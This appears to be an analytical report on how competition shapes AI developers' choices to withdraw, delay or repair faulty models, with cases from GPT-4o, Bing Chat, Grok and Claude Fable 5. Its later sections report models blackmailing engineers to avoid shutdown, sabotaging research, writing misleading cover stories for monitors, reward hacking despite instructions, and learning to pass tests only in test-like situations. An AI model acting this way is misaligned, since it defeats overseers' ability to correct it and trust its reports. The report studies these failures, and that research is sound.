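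When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Subscribers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Only paying customers regained access to GPT-4o, and most users stayed on GPT-5.

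Much of GPT-4o's warmth came from a training method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

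OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o in late October 2025, when Altman said in a public question session that the model was harming some users. He promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

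On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The newspaper To Vima notes that this could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because they had to pay at least $20 a month and select it in a submenu for every new chat.

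People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, which was that the company found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. Lawyers for people suing OpenAI credited the lawsuits for the decision. A California judge had just consolidated 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, or in at least one case killed someone else.

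It is unclear how much these worries contributed to the decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, and it probably would have eventually removed an unpopular older model even if that model had never harmed anyone. But given what officials said in private, the model's misbehaviour may have affected when it was removed.

The removal was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still build on it through OpenAI's API. By this report's definition, OpenAI had restricted the model further without retiring it, though it had ended the use that worried people most.

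Some users thought removing GPT-4o was itself harmful. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, several of which demanded that OpenAI keep it. A company deciding whether to withdraw such a model has to weigh harm to people who lose it against harm to people who keep using it, and it has little systematic evidence about either.

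The financial penalty for GPT-4o's behaviour came slowly. The Raines sued four months after their son's death, and courts had not decided most of the claims when OpenAI removed the model. The company's legal trouble over ChatGPT continued after the removal. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new cases brought in October 2026 by eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs. A manager who must meet a daily-user target by December may give little weight to a judgment that could come years later.

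### Bing Chat in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, built with technology from OpenAI. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them, or insisted that the year was still 2022. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had received complaints about similar behaviour during an earlier test in India.

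Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages, so the limit had little effect on most users. It raised the limit to six exchanges four days later and kept relaxing it over the following months.

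The limit prevented the long conversations in which the chatbot most often turned hostile, but it left the underlying model unchanged, and the model might have behaved the same way if conversations had been allowed to run longer. Microsoft could have closed the preview and left people with the ordinary search engine, which already worked and made money. The obvious reason not to was competition from Google, which had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Bing's launch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google in an interview that week that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

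His remark shows that Microsoft saw the launch as a challenge to Google, but not that it would have closed the preview without that competition. The worst conversations were disturbing, but there was no sign that they had caused serious injury, and a simple limit on conversation length stopped most of them. A monopolist might also have kept the preview open, though it would have had less reason to relax the limit after four days. Microsoft, however, said it made that change because users wanted longer conversations.

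### Grok in July 2025 and January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched off Grok's text replies the same day. It also removed the instructions that it said had caused the posts. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

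In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that the faulty instructions had been active for about 16 hours and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, withdrawing the model would have achieved little, since replacing the instructions would have solved the problem. Outsiders could not check xAI's claim about the cause. However, instructions can only bring out behaviour a model is already capable of, and a model with a better disposition might have ignored an instruction to match an extremist's tone.

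xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, as previously scheduled on the night of 9 July, about a day after the posts. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and sometimes answered "Hitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. By 15 July, xAI had again changed the model's instructions to correct its behaviour, and it kept the model on sale.

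These faults were minor compared with the posts of 8 July, but a few days of extra testing might have caught them. The timing fits the idea that competition makes developers impatient. However, there is no public evidence that xAI considered a delay and rejected it for fear of a rival, and Musk's companies have often kept to fast schedules even where competition was weak.

In January 2026, users of X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers, which kept the feature available to the users who brought in money. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including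 for subscribers.

People were misusing one of the model's abilities, so the case is weak evidence of how xAI treats a model with a bad disposition, but the company did extend a restriction once governments became involved. Competition for customers gave the people in the photographs little protection because they had no subscriptions to cancel.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most complete withdrawal of a leading model resulted from a government order, not misbehaviour. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order was an export control issued by the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could not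 check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The concern was about a dangerous capability, and nobody accused the model of deceiving its users or acting without permission.

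Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic objected to the order as disproportionate. Anthropic mainly argued that withdrawing Fable 5 gained little. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In effect, Anthropic was claiming that r in the earlier formula for a single company, the chance that a rival's model would cause the harm anyway, was close to 1. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, which covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A different jailbreak might have given access to skills that other models lacked.

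The company could withdraw the model quickly because it had another one to offer. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Willison (2026), a programmer who was testing his access every minute, lost it at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. The error message told him to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to detect the technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the next day customers regained access to Fable 5, with the same underlying model but tighter restrictions.

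Anthropic did not choose this withdrawal, so it does not show how willing the company is to give up a model. It does show that a developer can withdraw its best model from every customer within hours and stay in business. When a company says that withdrawing a model would be impractical, the obstacle is therefore more likely to be commercial than technical, at least while an older model is still running.

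### Why some responses were faster than others

The cases differ most in how easily outsiders could see the fault and in whether the developer had something else to offer.

| Case | Was the fault public before the developer acted? | Time to act | Available substitute | What the response removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes | First change within three days, rollback within five | March version | The update, but not all the flattery |
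| GPT-4o itself | Partly; much of the harm was in private chats | More than nine months after Altman acknowledged the fault | GPT-5, from August 2025 | The model, from ChatGPT only |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Yes | Ten days after launch | Ordinary search | Long conversations |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Yes | Same day | Earlier instructions | The posts and the faulty instructions |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Yes | About two weeks for the first limit | Grok without image editing | Some kinds of editing |
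| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | No; the government acted on a report | Under five hours after the order | Opus 4.8 | The whole model, for 18 days |

Developers responded within days when anyone could post a screenshot of the fault, which fits the earlier point about faults that customers notice. Flattery in a private conversation is harder to see, and users may not report it because they enjoy it. But most cases that reached the press involved visible faults, so the table can't show how often developers fail to act on hidden ones.

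Neither rivalry nor users' attachment slowed the April rollback much, because people had used the update for only a few days. Attachment can't explain why Microsoft kept its chatbot open, since the preview was ten days old. Rivalry with Google is a better explanation, though Microsoft may have kept the chatbot open simply because it was easy to restrict.

OpenAI attributes its decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 to users' attachment to the model, which is the obvious explanation. But attachment overlaps with competition as an explanation, because a subscriber who missed GPT-4o could cancel and pay Google or Anthropic instead. If OpenAI had been the only seller, many of the same people would have complained and then used GPT-5. It is not known how many users threatened to leave.

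Turley's October message is more direct evidence that rivalry weakened OpenAI's caution, because he linked competitive pressure to the complaint that the safer model did not appeal to users. The pressure was also rising when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that its most devoted users loved. In early December, about two months before OpenAI announced the removal, Altman had declared a "code red" over Google and put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of side projects such as the company's video generator, the Wall Street Journal reported (Schechner, Jin and Hagey 2025).

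OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite strong competition, but the competition seems to have made it wait until it had a replacement with much of the same appeal. With that replacement, OpenAI had little to lose by removing GPT-4o. But the need for similar appeal also gave the company a reason to put some of GPT-4o's warmth into the successor, and warmth was hard to separate from the flattery that had caused the trouble.

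## Disputes with safety teams over release dates

OpenAI admitted that it had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users despite doubts among its staff. The evidence for most other such disputes comes from employees. They may know things that companies don't announce, such as whether a manager mentioned Google when setting a launch date. But some repeat what colleagues told them, some now work for a competitor, and many speak only anonymously. A claim deserves more weight if a named person witnessed the event or swore to it in court, and more still if the company confirms it.

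### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told the New York Times that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. According to the article, carried by the NZ Herald, colleagues had told him that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop a wider release.

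Kokotajlo gave his name and was prepared to forfeit about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. He was therefore probably sincere, but his account was second-hand. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the story, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature based on older models in India in late 2020.

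Microsoft abandoned part of this denial after a New Yorker investigation appeared in April 2026, confirming that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

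That settles which model Microsoft used, but not whether the board had approved the test. The evidence on approval comes from the New Yorker's reporting and former staff. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that the launch in India without initial approval showed the company failing to uphold its safety processes, Courthouse News reported. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, and told them that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

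The role of rivalry in the test is less clear. Microsoft wanted to take search users from Google, but a test the public didn't know about could not win many. Rivalry is more likely to have played a part in the public launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft of the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine.

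Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended early release that month, saying "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary users do find faults that testers miss, but their complaints help only if somebody reads them. Semafor quotes a tweet claiming that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The man who wrote it later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

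Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to avoid review. She testified under oath that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

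Murati and Campbell both testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer. Murati now runs another competitor. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its original non-profit mission, so the verdict does not show whether either witness was right about the safety reviews.

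### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first major model that OpenAI put through its new procedure for testing whether a model could help people cause a catastrophe, for example by building a biological weapon. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous people, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before testing began, and testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

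A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests confirmed that they took one week. He said that this was long enough to complete them but that the timing was "squeezed". Afterwards, he said, the team had said, "Let's not do it again." A company spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

The team had prepared for a short test by holding practice runs and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the company's leaders also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

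Under this plan, OpenAI could have rejected the newest version and kept its launch date, losing only whatever that version did better. In the formula for a single company, the weekly cost of holding back (m + k) would have shrunk to the difference in value between two versions of the same model. Other developers could do the same whenever they face a deadline. The plan works only if the tests find the fault in time, though, and a week leaves little time to deal with anything unexpected.

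A longer test might not have revealed the faults that later made GPT-4o notorious. The test was for dangerous capabilities, and staff expected the model to pass. A year later, OpenAI still had no release test for flattery.

The Post's sources did not explain why OpenAI's leaders chose the date. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, so it probably wanted to make its announcement before Google did. If so, OpenAI set the deadline that shortened the tests because of competition with Google. But nobody has said that OpenAI released the model despite tests finding a serious fault.

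#### The resignations

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was a senior manager with first-hand knowledge and made the accusation under his own name, but it describes the company's priorities in general and doesn't identify a model that OpenAI released over his objection. William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, was slightly more specific, saying he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

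Few people made such statements openly, and fear of losing money may be one reason. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company said in 2024 that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. Even so, the public record of earlier disputes is probably incomplete.

Competition can also strengthen the position of safety staff, because they can move to a competitor, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. A developer that routinely overrules them may lose them, which gives it some reason to listen, but this leverage is limited. After Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, OpenAI spread their team across other parts of the company.

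### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. A month later, CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* drew on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, some anonymous, who described shortcuts in testing across the industry. They said employees faced increasingly tight deadlines and believed they could not risk falling behind in releasing models.

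CNBC's sources explicitly blame competition, unlike those who described GPT-4o's week of tests. But they describe a general trend and do not identify a model that went on sale after failing a test. CNBC also quotes a February 2025 memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". The memo shows impatience at the top of Google, though Brin may have meant products that refuse harmless requests.

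The number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test is. Suppose testers working by hand need three weeks on average to come across a particular fault. If they are equally likely to find it at any moment, the chance that they find it within t weeks is

1 − exp(−t/3)

The chance of finding the fault is 28% after one week of testing and 99% after three months. If automation allows ten times as much testing per day, the chance after one week rises to 96%. A developer could then cut testing from three months to one week and still find most of the faults that somebody has thought to look for. Automation doesn't speed up the search for other faults. Those may take as long to find as before, in which case a shorter test would let more of them through.

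### The employees' letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, senior managers were saying publicly that competition made it hard to slow down. By late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number soon reached 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

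The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace.

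The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

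OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The signatories used their own names, and several of them help decide what their companies do. This makes the letter unusually good evidence that developers don't expect rivals to match their restraint. *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* (The Indian Express) reports that Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if that is bad for humanity.

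However, executives who say competition prevents them from slowing down are also excusing their own decisions. And the letter is about the speed of research, while a company that feels unable to slow its research may still be able to discard one faulty snapshot, which is usually a much smaller loss.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger is already so great that a company would be right to stop alone, and its example would make it easier for others to stop. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, did not yet agree but had become less confident in that disagreement over the previous two weeks. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the models are. Similarly, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's games hold back only above a certain level of danger.

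### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

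Part of their concern is misbehaviour rather than dangerous skill. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Training by trial and error also makes models better at cheating for a higher score. Employees who knew a release's possible consequences told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

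OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article names none of the employees and includes no direct answer from executives to the accusation about profits.

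One aggrieved person is unlikely to have invented the story, given how many sources there are. But readers can't tell how many of the sources work at each company, or how many of their colleagues disagree. The accusation about profits is also a prediction. None of the sources described a case in which executives had already released one of these models over their staff's objections, and OpenAI had recently chosen caution by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

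Company leaders' public statements were close to the employees' view. Two days before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled. Exame (2026) notes that neither company had stopped releasing other models. OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before the article appeared.

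If both companies are holding back their best models, neither loses many customers to the other by waiting. Waiting would then hurt their businesses much less than the gap between their internal and public models suggests. This restraint would also be fragile, since one release could make waiting more damaging for everyone else.

The accounts differ both in how well outsiders can check them and in whether they blame a rival.

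| Claim | Who made it, and what the company accepts | Reason given for the haste |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval (2022) | Named former employees, one under oath; Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it | None |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week (2024) | Three anonymous people; OpenAI confirms the week but says it was enough | A launch date set by leaders |
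| Safety took second place to products at OpenAI (2024) | Leike, by name; no particular release identified | The appeal of new products |
| Developers took shortcuts in testing (2025) | More than a dozen professionals, some anonymous | Fear of falling behind |
| Companies can't slow AI research alone (2026) | Over 1,000 named employees; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter | Competition between companies and countries |
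| Executives may release unsafe models (2026) | Anonymous sources; both companies say they may hold back | Profit |

### Launches close together

Release dates are public, so they offer a way to look for the influence of rivals without relying on insiders. Several launches in 2026 came close together:

- **5 February:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day.
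- **April:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release. OpenAI announced a similarly restricted model a week later, according to Kutuzov, in *Particularly dangerous*.
- **1 and 3 September:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.
- **9 to 18 November:** Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th. Google also launched a model in this period.

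In March 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard and OpenAI released GPT-4. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition at that time "a race to the bottom".

Chance alone would produce many such coincidences. Suppose three companies each release six important models a year, on unrelated days. That is a modest assumption, since Anthropic released at least five between February and November 2026. This makes 108 pairs of launches by different companies. Each pair has about a 5 in 365 chance of falling within two days of each other, which gives an average of about 1.5 close pairs a year. The chance of at least two in a year, as with the February and September launches, is about 44%. All three companies should launch within the same ten days roughly once every two or three years.

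Companies also launch models more often than they used to, so more launches fall close to a rival's. In the summer of 2026, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond extrapolated the pace of releases in a straight line to roughly one new leading model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a pace would make sense. At that pace, every launch would fall close to a rival's, whether or not companies were reacting to each other.

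Even if releases cluster more than chance predicts, they could have a shared cause. Developers that receive the same new chips at about the same time may finish training at about the same time. Conferences and share sales also attract announcements. OpenAI announced that Astra was coming on 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 came out. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to impress investors while reassuring governments.

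Governments can also affect release dates. In June 2026 Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. The Information described such limited releases as a new normal after the Trump administration's clash with Anthropic.

Even if companies react to each other's releases, they may not be cutting safety work. A company can finish testing a model, keep it ready, and release it on the same day as a rival's to share the press coverage. Hardly any company could train and test a large model in the two days between Fable 5.1 and Astra, so any reaction that fast must have involved a model that was almost ready. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. The April announcements also show that companies can copy one another's caution.

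### Data that could isolate a rival's effect

To measure how a rival's launch affects testing, researchers would need to know what the developer had planned beforehand. For each model, they would need the planned release date on the day the final version was ready, the actual date, the number of days of testing, and the faults that staff knew about at launch. They could then compare models whose rivals launched unexpectedly during testing with models whose rivals did not:

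testing days = a + b × (surprise rival launch) + c × (size of the step in capability) + error

If competition shortens testing, b is negative. The faults known at launch would help show whether the shorter testing matters. If models have no more known faults than before, developers may be cutting tests that found little, although shorter tests would also leave more faults undiscovered. If the number of serious known faults rises, competition is weakening the checks that keep faulty models from being released. If b is close to zero but release dates still move towards rivals' launches, companies are adjusting the timing of their publicity without changing their tests.

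Researchers can measure how a rival's launch affects testing only if the launch is a surprise. A company that expects a rival in May may plan a short test months ahead, so its plan would already reflect the competition. Researchers would therefore also want to know when the company first set its release date and why. Much of this information is usually missing. For example, the public knows that GPT-4o's tests took one week, but not how long OpenAI would have tested it without a launch date in May.

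Hill and Stein could study how structural biologists rush their work because the Protein Data Bank publishes the dates and quality of each team's work. AI developers keep most of the equivalent information private. An outside evaluator could record the planned release date and the model's known faults before each launch, then publish both a year later, when they would no longer help a competitor.

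Even with good records, researchers could at first detect only large effects. If testing times vary from model to model with a standard deviation of ten days, they would need about 16 launches with a surprise rival and 16 without to have a good chance of detecting a ten-day cut in testing time. Detecting a three-day cut would take nearly 180 of each, or about 20 years at 18 launches a year.

An unexpected event that weakens one competitor could also help show whether rivalry shortens tests. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic's competitors had less to fear from waiting. If rivalry shortens tests, they should have tested for longer during those weeks. But the government's action probably also made them more cautious about the government, so a longer test of GPT-5.6 could have come from either cause.

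## Repairing the behaviour and keeping the model

A developer that can get a model through its tests with another week of training has little commercial reason to discard it. Training a replacement could take months, and the new model might be less capable. Suppose a repair takes one week and a replacement takes 13. In the earlier illustrative figures, each week of delay costs $100 million with close rivals and $30 million without them, so the extra 12 weeks would cost $1.2 billion or $360 million, excluding computing. If a serious incident would cost the company $5 billion, the replacement would have to lower the chance of one by 24 percentage points to justify the wait with close rivals, and by about 7 points without them.

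A repaired model might still carry that much extra risk if the repair changed only the behaviour that the tests detect and left the disposition to misbehave in place.

### Passing a test after failing it

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 10 of which have a hidden fault, such as a tendency to falsify results when a task is hard. A test catches 80% of the faulty models and never fails a sound one. If the developer discards the eight it catches, 92 models remain, and two of them are faulty.

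Suppose the developer retrains those eight until they pass. Retraining cures four of them, but the other four learn to avoid the behaviour only in situations that resemble the test. All 100 models now pass, but six are still faulty, down from ten. Half of the retrained models have the fault, compared with about 2% of the models that passed the first time. Someone who sees only the final scores can't tell the two groups apart.

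Like Ofria's digital organisms, the four models whose behaviour was not repaired need not intend to deceive anyone. A model that is honest everywhere and one that is honest only in test-like situations get the same score, so training on that score does not favour the first.

Let f be the share of candidates with the fault, c the share of faulty models that the test catches, and u the share of caught models that retraining cures. The share of faulty models among those that finally pass is

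- f(1 − c) / (1 − fc) if the developer discards the models it catches
- f(1 − cu) if it retrains them

The table uses c = 0.8 and u = 0.5.

| Faulty at the start | Faulty after discarding | Faulty after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 2 of 92 (2%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| 90 of 100 | 18 of 28 (64%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

The second row could describe candidates that all learned from the same faulty scoring procedure, which is the situation Hendrycks warns about. Discarding models then does worse than retraining them, because most of the models that pass are faulty ones the test missed. At these rates, retraining is better when more than about 83% of candidates have the fault. A developer deciding whether to retire a model therefore needs to estimate how likely the next one is to have the same fault.

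If only 10% of candidates are faulty, replacing a caught model with a new one that passes cuts the chance of a fault from 50% to about 2%. For the company with close rivals, this justifies the 12 extra weeks only if a faulty model has at least a 50% chance of causing a serious incident, while for the monopolist a 15% chance is enough. When the chance of an incident is between 15% and 50%, competition leads the company to keep a model it would otherwise replace, even though it knows the repair may have failed.

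Developers can reduce the danger by keeping a second test out of training and using it only at the end. If that test also catches 80% of faulty models, and retraining hasn't affected how they behave on it, about one of the six would pass. But a company with a launch date to meet may be tempted to retrain its models until they pass the second test too, which would bring back the original problem.

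### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic faced this problem after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to repair the behaviour. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it took the unethical option 22% of the time.

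The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that declined the unethical option. That reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

By that measure, the fault had almost disappeared. But training on scenarios like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such repairs risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

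Anthropic released two models trained partly in this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic repaired with broader methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

One of the broader methods used conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools to misuse, so these conversations look little like the test. Even so, training on 3 million tokens (fragments of text) from them improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in a wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step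 in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

This is the best evidence here that a repair can improve a model's behaviour beyond the test that prompted it. The repair depended on finding the cause. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and the researchers think that Claude, when acting on its own with tools, fell back on what it had learned about AI from sources such as science fiction. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

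In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later reported four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The researchers were looking for new faults, so their findings don't mean that fixing the blackmail caused these failures. But a good score on the blackmail test was evidently a poor guide to how models behave in other situations.

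### Cheating that survives correction

The easiest repair is to change a model's instructions, as xAI did after Grok's antisemitic posts. This seems to work less well against *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which the model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the model cheated in 95% of attempts. The most effective prompts reduced the rate only to 70%.

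Further training can remove misbehaviour in one setting but leave it in another. Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training based on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer that tested the model only in chats would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

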